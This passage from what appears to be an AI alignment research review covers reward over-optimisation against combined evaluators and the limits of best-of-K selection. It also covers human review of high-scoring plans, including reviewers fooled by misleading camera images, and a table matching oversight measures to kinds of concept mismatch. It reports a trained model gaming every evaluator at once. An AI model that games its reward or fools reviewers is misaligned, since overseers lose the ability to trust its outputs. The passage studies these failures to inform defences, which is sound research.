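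Combining evaluators has also failed to prevent over-optimisation during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgements of several others. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The paper suggests that the model found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

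Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper bound on the expected loss when developers choose the highest-scoring of K answers instead of the best one. The bound is 2√(2v log K), where v limits how often large errors occur in the average score. Going from 32 answers to 1,000 raises the bound by only 41%, so keeping v small matters more than limiting the number of answers. Rare large errors make v large. In the plans example, ordinary errors have a variance of about 0.2, but an error of size 10 in one of every 10,000 plans raises v to at least 5.4. Afrin and Shihab tested a related bound on real data, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance, and it was uninformative in all 855 settings. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

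Having people review the highest-scoring plans can lose much less than restricting the whole search. Suppose developers compare 100,000 plans and have people review every plan that scores above 4. That would be about 13 plans, ten of them bad. If the reviewers reject all ten, the best remaining plan has an expected value of 3.9, so the only loss is the reviewers' time. If the target proposes bad plans one time in 100, the reviewers have about 1,000 plans to check. And if they judge by the same camera images that led to the false high scores, they will approve the bad plans, and the expected value returns to −4.7.

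### Matching the measures to the mismatch

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems that each require their own methods. The four forms of mismatch also seem to need different methods.

| Measure | Target splits the concept | Target merges concepts | Concept is a messy function of the target's | Target has a new concept |
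|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating tests | Work if someone labels the new kinds separately | Work: lies and mistakes matched for topic get the same scores | Find cases where a simple probe fails | Work only if someone thinks to vary the new concept |
| Disagreement between maps | Flags kinds absent from the fitting data | Misses it, because all well-fitted maps give the same average | Misses it if every map is too simple | Flags it unless the source's errors have fixed the map |
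| Distance and residuals | Show extra detail, but not whether it matters | Miss it, because the target's activity doesn't contain the difference | May show a poor fit without explaining it | Show unexplained activity, much of it harmless |
| New labels | Repair it once people decide what counts | Can't repair it, because the information is missing | Repair it with enough labels and a flexible probe | Repair it where people can recognise the new cases |
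| De Blanc's translation | Tends to give the new kinds the old value | Gives an average of the old values | Possible in small ontologies, infeasible in large ones | Tends to ignore the concept unless it affects actions or observations |
| Less optimisation or human review | Review helps if the kinds differ in value | Limits the damage; reviewers need evidence from outside the target | Limits the damage while the probe is unreliable | Limits the damage; review fails if the reviewers are fooled too |
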